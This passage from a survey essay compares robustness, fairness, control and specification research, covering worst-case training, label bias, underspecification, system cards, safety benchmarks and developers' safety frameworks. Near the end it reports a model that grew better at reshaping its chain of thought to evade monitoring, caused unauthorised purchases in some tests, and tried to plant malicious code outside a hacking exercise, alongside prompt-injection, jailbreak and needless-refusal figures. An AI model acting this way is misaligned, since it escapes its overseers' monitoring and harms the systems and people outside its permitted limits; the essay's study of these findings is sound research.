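Researchers also have to decide what to count as part of the system. *The Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The filter is part of the design if the system includes it, but a control around the system if the system is only the language model. The bank faces the same choice with its loan officers. Assessing the model alone would show that it handed over the difficult cases as planned, while including the officers would show that they had time to read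 only 100 of the 500 files.

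## Do the four problems share the same mathematics?

Researchers on robustness, fairness and control often work on the same optimisation problems. They either minimise the worst of several losses, or minimise an average loss while keeping some other quantity below a limit. This is the strongest methodological argument for treating the areas as a single field, because a method developed for one application might also work in another. Ideas have moved between fairness and robustness, but the same optimisation problem often needs a different solution in each application. None of these methods can correct a badly chosen label.

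### Training for the worst case

Empirical risk minimisation makes the average loss small for data from one distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation starts from a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet, and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(y,f_\phi(x))\big]$$

Suppose 90% of a bank's applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B. Model 1 misclassifies 5% of group A and 40% of group B, an average of 8.5% across all applicants. Model 2 misclassifies 10% and 15%, an average of 10.5%. Empirical risk minimisation selects model 1 because its average is lower. Now let 𝒬 contain every mixture of the two groups. The worst mixture for either model is group B alone, where model 1 misclassifies 40% and model 2 only 15%, so worst-case training selects model 2. Model 2 makes two more errors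 per 100 applicants on average if the mix of applicants stays the same, but fewer than model 1 if group B grows to more than a sixth of applicants.

The calculation is the same if A and B are two hospitals, one of which supplied 90% of the records. For adversarial examples, 𝒬 contains every distribution that an attacker can produce by changing each input by at most ε, and the training objective becomes

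$$\min_{\phi}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(y_i,f_\phi(x_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

The one-step attack on the panda image is a quick approximation of the inner maximum. Reachability analysis also involves a maximum and a minimum, with the wind or a second pilot as the opponent, but it is based on the closest approach of two aircraft instead of an average over many cases. The search for the worst case differs a good deal between these problems.

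| Problem | What the worst case ranges over | Usual way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Small changes to each input | Follow the gradient of the loss for each input |
| Known groups or hospitals | All mixtures of them | Give more weight to those with a high loss |
| Unknown groups | All distributions within a set distance of the training data | Give more weight to single examples with a high loss |
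| Wind or another aircraft | Disturbances within stated limits | Work backwards from the end of the period |

Someone also has to choose the set 𝒬. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that a very broad set can produce overly pessimistic models, optimized for cases unlikely to occur. A narrow set, however, gives no protection against anything outside it.

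### Fairness when nobody records the groups

Online services often don't know which demographic group a user belongs to. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed worst-case training for this situation. Their set 𝒬 contains every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. In practice, the training minimises

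$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;L-\eta)^2\big]$$

for some threshold η. Examples with a loss below η count for nothing, and examples far above it count heavily. If η is 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1. A group with high losses therefore dominates the total even though the data don't identify its members. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that if every group makes up at least a known share of the users, a suitable distance makes the worst-case loss an upper bound on the loss of each group.

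They were particularly concerned about users who leave. Suppose a service must choose one setting between −1 and 1. Half of its users want −1, the other half want 1, and each user's loss is the distance between the setting and what they want. Every setting has an average loss of 1. But if a single user from the second group leaves, the setting with the lowest average loss is −1, and everyone still in the second group has a loss of 2. More of them then leave, so the next training set contains even fewer of them. Minimising the worst group's loss would keep the setting at 0.

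Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a similar process with two groups, each of which gained 1,000 new users per round. With ordinary training, accuracy for the group that happened to shrink fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With worst-case training, accuracy for that group stayed at about 80%.

They also tested the method on autocomplete programs trained on 366,361 tweets in either African-American or standard American English. Each of 1,000 people recruited online retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the help of one of the programs. For the minority dialect, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the program from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction fell only slightly for the majority dialect. Because participants retyped assigned tweets, the test measures how well the programs handled a dialect more than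 what its speakers think of the programs. Hashimoto and colleagues calculated the changes over time from the survey answers, without running the service.

They considered the method unsuitable for decisions on loans, crime or university admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. They also identified a conflict with security. Statisticians who suspect data tampering usually give outliers less weight, but this method gives them more. An attacker who adds mislabelled examples to the training data can therefore make them look like a neglected minority. In 2018, it was an open question whether one algorithm could protect unknown groups and also resist such an attacker.

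### Why worst-case training failed in large networks

Sagawa and colleagues assumed that the groups in the training data are known. They tested the method on three tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples but not for all:

- Telling waterbirds from landbirds in 4,795 composite pictures. Most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 appeared over land.
- Telling blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men.
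- Deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, in 206,175 pairs. Words like "never" usually signalled a contradiction, but in 1,521 pairs the second sentence followed from the first despite such a word.

At first, worst-case training achieved little. On the hair task, accuracy for the worst group was 41.1% with or without it. Large networks can classify almost every training example correctly, even in the smallest group. The worst group's training loss is therefore already close to zero, so the method has almost nothing to reduce, and the errors appear only on new data.

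The remedy was stronger regularisation, which means measures that stop a model from fitting its training data exactly. Sagawa and colleagues either penalised large parameters more heavily or stopped training early. With the heavier penalty, worst-case training raised accuracy for the worst group to 86.7% on the hair task and 84.6% on the bird task. The same penalty lowered ordinary training's accuracy for these groups to 37.8% and 21.3%, because when a network can't fit every example, ordinary training concentrates the errors in the smallest group.

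They also compared worst-case training with a simpler method that gives more weight to examples from small groups, similar to Shimodaira's weighting for covariate shift. The table gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, both measured after a wider search for good settings.

| Task | Ordinary training | More weight for small groups | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
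| Hair colour | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

This is good evidence that a method can transfer. The groups depended on the background in one task, on gender in another and on a quirk of the data in the third. The same algorithm helped on all three, though it lowered average accuracy by one to four percentage points. However, Sagawa and colleagues knew which shortcut to guard against and had group labels for every training example.

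### Constraints and penalties

A designer can also minimise the average loss *R* while keeping a second quantity *C* below a limit *d*. For a fairness constraint, *C* might be the difference between two groups' error rates. For a safety constraint, it might be the expected number of hours that an infusion pump spends outside its safe range, and *R* is then the negative of the reward. Both fit the same Lagrangian form:

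$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; R(\phi)+\lambda\,\big(C(\phi)-d\big)$$

The multiplier λ is a penalty that rises while the model exceeds the limit, as it did for the infusion pump. Suppose the bank allows its two groups' error rates to differ by at most 10 percentage points. With model 1 they differ by 35 points, 25 above the limit, and with model 2 by 5 points, 5 below it. The totals are 8.5 + 25λ for model 1 and 10.5 − 5λ for model 2, so model 2 becomes the better choice once λ passes 1/15.

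Worst-case training over groups fits this form too. Minimising the largest group loss is the same as minimising a number *t* while keeping every group's loss at or below *t*. The multipliers act as weights on the groups. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm raises the weight of a group with a high loss much as a safe reinforcement learning program raises its penalty.

The problems also share a weakness, which is that minimizing a weighted average can miss the model with the best worst case. Suppose the bank can choose between three models. Model A misjudges 5% of one group and 40% of the other, model B does the reverse, and model C misjudges 25% of both. Model C has the best worst case, but no choice of weights selects it, because its weighted average is always 25%, while A or B always has one of 22.5% or less. Sagawa and colleagues proved that suitable weights always exist for a large class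 of simple models (those with a convex loss), and used a counterexample like this one to show that they may not exist for others, such as neural networks.

In 2018 Alekh Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem in fair classification by choosing at random between several models. If the bank uses A for half of its applicants and B for the other half, it misjudges 22.5% of each group on average. This solution is questionable for a pump, because choosing at random between a safe policy and an unsafe one can keep the expected harm below the limit while still endangering the patients who get the unsafe policy.

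Fairness and safety constraints also differ in whether breaking them during training can hurt anyone. The Lagrangian method typically breaks the limit many times while it searches for the right penalty. This harms nobody when a bank trains its model on old records, but a robot that learns by trial and error may hit someone. Control engineers instead use filters that check each command. The Lagrangian form can describe both kinds of constraint, but a program that solves the bank's problem would not make the robot safe.

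### Invariance across hospitals and groups

A model that relies on the presence of a blood test fails at a hospital that tests everyone. Some robustness researchers therefore look for features that have the same relation to the label everywhere. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in 2019 and called it invariant risk minimisation. The model first condenses each input *x* into a summary Φ(*x*). For two hospitals *e*₁ and *e*₂, the summary should satisfy

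$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]\qquad\text{for every } h$$

This means that patients with the same summary have the same chance of serious illness at both hospitals. A summary that records only whether a patient had the blood test fails this condition, because most tested patients are seriously ill at the first hospital but few are at the second.

If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are demographic groups instead of hospitals, the condition is sufficiency, the fairness criterion close to Cleary's definition of test bias. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, listed several such pairs:

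| What the method does | Name in robustness research | Name in fairness research |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the average loss equal in every group | Risk extrapolation | CVaR fairness |
| Minimises the loss for the worst distribution near the training data | Distributionally robust optimisation | Fairness without demographics |
| Makes the outcome equally likely for cases with the same summary | Invariant risk minimisation | Group sufficiency |
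| Makes predictions equal on average for cases with the same outcome | Conditional domain-adversarial training | Equalised odds |

The conflict between fairness criteria also applies to hospitals. Chouldechova's formula shows that an imperfect model making yes-or-no predictions can't meet both of the last two conditions when the base rates differ. In the pneumonia study, the disease was far more common in images from one source than in those from another, so a robustness researcher would have had to choose between the two conditions, as courts and software companies do.

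Creager and colleagues also used fairness research to improve robustness. Fairness researchers had found ways to protect groups that nobody had recorded, and Creager and colleagues adapted these to data that nobody has divided into hospitals or other settings. They first train an ordinary model, then split the training examples into two sets so that this model breaks the invariance condition as badly as possible. In the bird pictures, this put most of the birds with an unusual background into the same set. They then train a new model across the two sets, using either invariant risk minimisation or worst-case training.

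This raised the accuracy for the worst group of birds from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for worst-case training with recorded groups. For the toxic comments in WILDS, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with recorded groups. Creager and colleagues also altered US census records so that race and sex helped predict income in the training data but misled the model in the test. Test accuracy was 31.1% with ordinary training, 61.3% with a fairness method for unknown groups, and 78.8% with the new method.

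The method works only if the ordinary model makes useful mistakes. In a test with coloured digits, the method helped when the ordinary model relied on colour, but failed when it had correctly learned the shapes, because the split then separated the wrong examples. For the toxic comments, the researchers chose their settings using the worst group's accuracy on a separate set of data, so somebody still had to record the groups for that set.

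### When the label is wrong

All these methods take the label as given. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a real counterpart to the hypothetical hospital that ranked patients by predicted cost. At this large academic hospital, a commercial program scored patients for a scheme that gave extra help to people with complex health needs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the scheme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. By industry estimates, US health systems apply programs of this type to about 200 million people a year.

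Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the label, because the program predicted the cost of care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients (about $1,800 a year less, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database). Comparing overall average costs would have hidden this gap, because Black patients had more chronic illnesses (1.9 compared with 1.2) and their care cost more on average ($8,442 compared with $7,540).

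This was a fairness failure caused by a specification problem. The program predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, so worst-case training over the two groups would have corrected little. If the program had predicted every patient's cost perfectly, its loss would have been zero in both groups, but it would still have ranked a Black patient below a White patient with the same illnesses whose care cost $1,800 more. Fixing this required a different label, which Obermeyer and colleagues needed medical records to find. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reported that a version they retrained on data about patients' health reduced the bias by 84%.

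When a model is trained to predict a proxy, useful information can also make it less accurate about the real target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, studied models that predict arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have each been arrested four times. Police make an arrest for one offence in two in the first person's neighbourhood and one in four in the second's, so the first person has probably committed about 8 offences and the second about 16. If both then move closer to an average of 10 offences, committing 9 and 13 more, the first can expect 4.5 new arrests and the second 3.25. A model that includes neighbourhood predicts arrests better, but it gives the less frequent offender the higher risk score. A model without this information would give both people the same score.

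Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that, for models that are linear in the extra information, a designer should leave that information out if, among otherwise similar people, it is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. The designer can measure the first relation, but the second usually rests on an assumption because nobody observes the true outcome. When they tested the idea on 25,918 felony cases from a US county, they had to simulate which people went on to offend.

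### Specialised methods against plain training

Even with a good label, the specialised methods may not be worth using. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared plain empirical risk minimisation with eight methods designed for settings that the model hasn't seen in training (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They used seven collections of images, such as photographs from several camera traps, and held out one part of each for testing. They trained 45,900 networks and chose each method's settings in the same way to make the comparison fair.

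No method beat plain training's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using only data from the training locations or styles, plain training averaged 67.0%, invariant risk minimisation 66.0%, worst-case training over groups 65.5% and the best method 67.2%. Their version of plain training also beat the best published results on four of the collections. They suspected that it did so because they used larger networks, tuned carefully and trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured pictures.

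This result need not contradict the large gains that Sagawa and colleagues reported, because the two tests pose different problems. Sagawa and colleagues' training data included birds on unusual backgrounds, and worst-case training gave those images more weight. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on locations and styles that were missing from the training data. Worst-case training over three hospitals covers every mixture of the three, but a fourth hospital with a different scanner is not a mixture of them. The formula is the same, but the set 𝒬 no longer contains the test distribution.

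The choice of settings also explains some of the disagreement. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used test-like data to choose settings, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% on the coloured digits and plain training scored 58.5%. Without such data, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. Creager and colleagues reused settings that earlier researchers had found with limited access to such data, and acknowledged that this gave an optimistic picture.

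### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Robustness and fairness failures can also share a cause outside the objective. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set a network's initial parameters, then determine which of these models training produces.

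Suppose a hospital trains two networks on the same records with different random starting values. One relies on lab results and the other on whether a doctor ordered the blood test. Both misjudge 10% of new patients at that hospital, so the usual test doesn't distinguish them. At a second hospital, one misjudges 12% and the other 30%.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data make the bad solution the most accurate one. For example, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious moles helped a model detect skin cancer in one collection of images. The most accurate model for that collection has to use the marks, so retraining with different random numbers wouldn't help. In an underspecified process, a good model may have the same average accuracy on the training distribution as a bad one.

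D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They changed only details that left the standard test score the same, then ran stress tests. Some tests compared accuracy between groups, as fairness researchers do. Others used shifted data, as robustness researchers do, or altered a single input to see whether the prediction changed when it shouldn't. The models' stress test results varied in every application, affecting both fairness and robustness.

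This supports a common diagnosis of the four problems and gives researchers in all these applications a reason to run several kinds of stress test. It doesn't give them a common remedy, because each test requires knowledge of the application, such as knowing that hospitals order blood tests differently or that a face classifier should work equally well on dark and light skin.

### Defences that work against each other

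If the problems had a common solution, a defence against one should often help with the others, or at least do no harm. In 2021 Han Xu and colleagues found that adversarial training can widen the gaps in accuracy between classes of images, so a network may become much worse at recognising some kinds of object than others. The researchers called this a fairness problem, although the classes were kinds of object and not groups of people.

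Privacy protection can have a similar effect. Differentially private training limits each record's influence on the model by capping its pull on the parameters at each training step and adding random noise. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this reduces accuracy most for groups with little data. To see why, suppose that 90 records from a large group each pull the parameters one way with a strength of 0.5, and 10 records from a small group each pull the other way with a strength of 4, because the model fits them badly. The totals are 45 and 40. With a cap of 1, they become 45 and 10, and the small group loses most of its influence. Worst-case training would instead increase the influence of these records.

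In *SoK*, a survey of such side effects, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) conjectured a common explanation, that defences affect other risks by changing how much a model overfits or memorises its training data. For example, an attacker can more easily find out whether someone's record was in the training data if the model has memorised it. The researchers used this idea to predict two side effects that nobody had studied, and confirmed both in experiments.

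However, an engineer can't predict from overfitting alone whether a defence will help or harm a small group. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, stronger regularisation reduced overfitting under both worst-case and ordinary training. For the worst group of birds, it raised accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6% under worst-case training but lowered it from 60.0% to 21.3% under ordinary training. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing defences against several risks, lists other factors that matter, such as model and dataset size, and reports that no one has yet evaluated them comprehensively. Until someone does, an engineer who adds a privacy defence to a fair model has to measure its fairness again.

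## Did general-purpose models bring the problems together?

Most spam filters, credit models and image classifiers do one job each, so a fault in one usually affects only one application. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, does many jobs for many customers. Its developer has to deal with bias, misuse, unreliable answers and badly specified goals in the same training process and weigh them in the same release decision. But developers still measure these problems separately, and most have no rule that would block a model's release because it discriminates.

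### Shared models and shared defects

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, used the name "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and other people adapt to many tasks. It called the growing reliance on a few such models homogenisation. An improvement to a shared model can benefit every application built on it, but every adapted model also inherits the shared model's defects. For example, other researchers had criticised BERT, a language model from Google, for judging similarity from an Anglocentric point of view. If a company adapts BERT to compare documents from several countries, the adapted model may inherit that point of view without the company knowing. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that developers of foundation models have a greater duty of care than developers of ordinary models.

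Homogenisation can also concentrate errors on the same people. Suppose three employers each use a model that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the models' errors are independent, about one qualified applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all three employers. If the employers share one model that makes the same errors each time, one in ten is rejected by all three, although each employer's error rate is still 10%. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested for this effect and found that sharing training data appears to make it worse. Results for sharing a foundation model were mixed and depended on how the researchers adapted it.

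Models from different companies can also share defects. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) describes how developers have settled on much the same approach, training a type of neural network called a transformer in the same basic way.

### One model from training to release

Developers publish their test results for a new model in a system card. It resembles the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short report on, among other things, how well a model works for different groups of people. Timnit Gebru and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had both tested commercial face classifiers, were among the co-authors. System cards have since become much longer and broader. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 already combined tests of safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty and alignment. Anthropic's July *System Card*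 (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has more than 190 pages.

Anthropic first trained Opus 5 on text from the internet and other sources, then trained it further to follow a written set of values called Claude's constitution. Paid workers help improve the company's models by choosing between answers and looking for inputs that make a model misbehave.

One such choice can involve several problems at once. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter rejecting a rental applicant. One draft suggests that people of the applicant's nationality don't pay their rent, a second cites an invented law, and a third is a refusal to help. A worker who ranks these drafts has to weigh unfairness against unreliability and excessive caution, but the ranking doesn't record the worker's reasons. A reward model trained on many such rankings combines them all in one score, which further training can over-optimise.

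The table covers Opus 5 from training to release. Anthropic does not use the headings robustness, fairness, control and specification, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Step | What Anthropic did | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| First training | Removed duplicates and filtered the text | None in particular, since gaps in the text can cause any of them |
| Further training | Trained the model to follow the constitution | Specification |
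| Tests for catastrophic risk | Measured whether the model could help people make weapons or automate AI research | Misuse, which fits none of the four well |
| Harmful and harmless requests | Tested 16 policy areas in seven languages | Specification, and robustness to hostile users |
| Bias tests | Tested for stereotypes and political even-handedness | Fairness |
| Attacks on agents | Hid hostile instructions in material that the model reads during a task | Robustness |
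| Alignment assessment | Looked for deception, cheating and broken restrictions | Specification |
| Release | Added filters and monitoring | Control and assurance |

Handling the problems together makes trade-offs between them visible. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 without product instructions, it responded harmlessly to 96.34% of harmful requests and refused 0.09% of harmless ones. In the Claude.ai app, which adds standing instructions, the figures were 98.54% and 0.47%. For every 10,000 requests of each kind, the app gave 220 fewer harmful responses and 38 more needless refusals. The instructions may not explain the whole difference, because the app always lets Opus 5 reason before it answers, while the first figures include tests without reasoning.

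The main test for stereotypes, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), shows another trade-off: avoiding stereotypes can make answers less accurate. One of its questions describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown", unless an extra sentence reveals that the 22-year-old couldn't remember people's names. Opus 5 answered every ambiguous question correctly, but only 81.6% of those with enough information. Its errors leaned slightly away from stereotypes. In one example, a family on welfare had skipped a meeting with a teacher and a well-off family had attended. Asked which family neglected its children's education, Opus 5 answered that nobody could tell.

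The attacks on agents are prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for someone else. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from a competition, chosen because they tended to work on several models. This is a form of homogenisation, since an attacker can often reuse the same attack on different models. The company found Opus 5 more resistant than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in every kind of task it tested.

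Control in the engineering sense is the weakest match. In some products, a classifier checks the actions a model proposes and blocks potentially dangerous ones. This resembles the filter a control engineer puts between a learned controller and a robot. But the engineer's filter comes with a proof based on the robot's dynamics, and the classifier lacks one because nobody has equations for everything an agent might do on a computer.

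### Benchmarks for several problems at once

Independent researchers also began testing for several problems together. In 2022 Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford published HELM, which compared 30 language models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured robustness by making small changes to the questions, such as adding typing errors, and fairness by changing the questions' dialect or the gender of the people mentioned. They found that accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across models. This is partly because a model that gets the original question wrong will usually get the altered one wrong too.

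DecodingTrust (2023) covered eight topics, including stereotypes, privacy, fairness and three kinds of robustness. It found GPT-4 more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but easier to mislead with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The paper suggested that this was because GPT-4 followed misleading instructions more precisely. TrustLLM (2024) tested 16 models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. More capable models generally did better, though some refused harmless requests.

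MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, later released the AILuminate benchmark. It covers 12 hazards, such as violent crime, weapons, hate, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice, and grades a model from "poor" to "excellent" by how often its answers break the benchmark's rules. In October 2025 MLCommons added a test of how much the results worsen under jailbreaks. AILuminate covers more kinds of harmful answers than the earlier benchmarks but fewer kinds of problem, and does not test whether a model refuses loans to one group more often than another. The 2026 system cards cover a wider range of problems, but Anthropic ran most of the tests of Opus 5 itself.

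### How much of a safety score is capability?

If a model improves on all these tests, researchers might count it as progress for the whole field. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked in *Safetywashing* whether safety scores measure anything beyond a model's general capability. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of results on which the models differ most. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results between models.

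They then compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here *m* is the number of models and *d_i* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

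The table gives some of their results. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score lower on safety.

| Subject | Tests that mostly followed capability | Tests that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness of language models | Sentences chosen to fool older models (ANLI), 81.5% | Three kinds of jailbreak, −28.4% to −42.8% |
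| Robustness of image models | Naturally difficult photographs, 97.9% | Tailored changes to pixels, −41.8% |
| Bias | BBQ questions with enough information, 76.8% | Ambiguous BBQ questions, −37.3%; decisions on loans, scholarships and transplants, 33.2% |
| Human preferences | MT-Bench, 78.7%; Chatbot Arena, 62.1% | |
| Ethics | Knowledge of moral norms, 82.2% | Not repeating the user's opinion back, −66.8% |
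| Knowledge useful for weapons and cyber-attacks | | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly measured capability. A company could improve these scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They argue that people can't reliably tell by intuition which tests have this problem. Some robustness tests closely followed capability and others didn't, and the same was true of bias tests, so a single score for either subject would hide the difference.

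Calibration shows how the choice of formula can decide the result. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 99%. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, adds a term for calibration error to a term that is small when a model is nearly always right. The first model scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the second scores 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better score because it is right more often. On a large knowledge test, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

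Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety research as work on goals that are measurably separate from general capability. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, had helped create two of the tests whose scores mostly rose with capability, one using difficult photographs and the other covering moral norms. The definition would drastically change the study of distribution shift. A tumour detector that works at a new hospital is safer for the patients there whether its developers used a special method or just a larger network. The correlations with capability are better evidence about where specialised research is still needed than about which problems belong to the field. They cover only models available by 2024, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change.

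### Scores that moved in different directions

Newer results give a reason to repeat the 2024 measurements. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, against an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates an 8.5% chance that a prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is both more capable and more resistant to these attacks than Sol, and OpenAI credits its robustness training for the resistance. Two models can't establish a trend, but the negative correlations between capability and resistance found in 2024 evidently don't always hold.

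Astra's other results also improved. In simulated office work with deliberately ambiguous instructions, it caused unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data, in 3.4% of tests, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor. But it became harder to monitor. OpenAI checks for misconduct by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and Astra's was often shorter and less revealing. Astra was also better at changing how its reasoning looked when instructed to. For reasoning of medium length, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaging the results for behaviour and monitoring would have hidden that one improved while the other got worse.

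One test of Astra also shows how hard it now is to classify a failure as one kind of problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes tried to plant malicious code in software outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A security researcher would see a dangerous attack, a reinforcement learning researcher a vague specification, and a control engineer a system outside its permitted limits. Because Astra often noted that the environment might be simulated, the institute could not tell how it would behave in a real one.

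### What the developers' frameworks cover

The strongest evidence against unity comes from the rules that developers set for themselves, usually called frontier safety frameworks. These define levels of capability or risk at which the company must take stated precautions. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applies classifiers, access controls and protection against theft of the model. When OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber-attacks, it tightened security even for internal work and paused work that did not comply.

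Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, report that the frameworks agree on setting such triggers for weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, but that most have none for discrimination. Under those frameworks, a model could perform much worse for Black users in housing, employment or criminal justice without setting off any of the required precautions. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA's framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale and sends such cases to an independent AI ethics committee for review. The framework from Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

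NVIDIA's reasoning is unusual because it starts from applications. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its catalogue of hazards suits a model with well-defined capabilities and a known use. For frontier models, NVIDIA added a list of broader risks that includes discrimination alongside cyber-attacks, weapons and manipulation.

Silva and Oduro argue that the usual frameworks embody a judgement about whose harm counts as a catastrophe. Developers could reply that a framework for catastrophes was never meant to cover every harm, and that they test for bias elsewhere. The Opus 5 card supports this reply in part, since its chapter on safeguards includes tests for bias. On BBQ questions that give enough information to answer, the bias score moved slightly further from zero, from −1.37% for Opus 4.8 to −2.00% for Opus 5, while accuracy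 rose from 72.1% to 81.6%. A change this small may mean nothing, but Anthropic reports the BBQ scores without naming a level that would require action, whereas its weapons thresholds determine which protections it must apply.

A trigger for discrimination would also be hard to write. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) start from the broad agreement that fairness depends on context. Because a general-purpose model serves many contexts, they consider it impossible to prescribe fair outcomes for it in advance. They propose instead to specify procedures for the providers who build a model and the deployers who put it to use.

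### Tests that still belong to one application

Deployers often have to follow rules specific to their industry, and these still apply when a product contains a language model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices according to their intended use, and lenders must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. Makers of industrial robots follow the ISO 10218 standard, which covers matters such as stopping safely when a person comes near.

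Developers' tests have moved closer to particular applications, such as health. OpenAI tested Astra on HealthBench Professional, which measures how well a model helps clinicians. Adjusted for answer length, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is useful to a hospital that wants a model to answer doctors' questions, but it isn't evidence that the same model could keep an infusion pump between 2 and 10 millilitres an hour.

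Similarly, a bank that wants to use Astra to assess loans still has to compare how often it wrongly refuses applicants from different groups, because those rates depend on its own applicants, its instructions to the model and the cut-off it chooses.

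## How have conferences, funders and governments joined or divided the field?

A bank may check whether a model wrongly refuses some groups more often than others, while a laboratory tests the same model for prompt injection. The researchers who develop these tests still tend to publish at different conferences and apply to different funders. Several conferences have invited more than one community since 2018. But the largest private donors mostly pay for work on advanced AI, and in 2025 the British and American governments narrowed the range of problems they wanted to study.

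### Conferences

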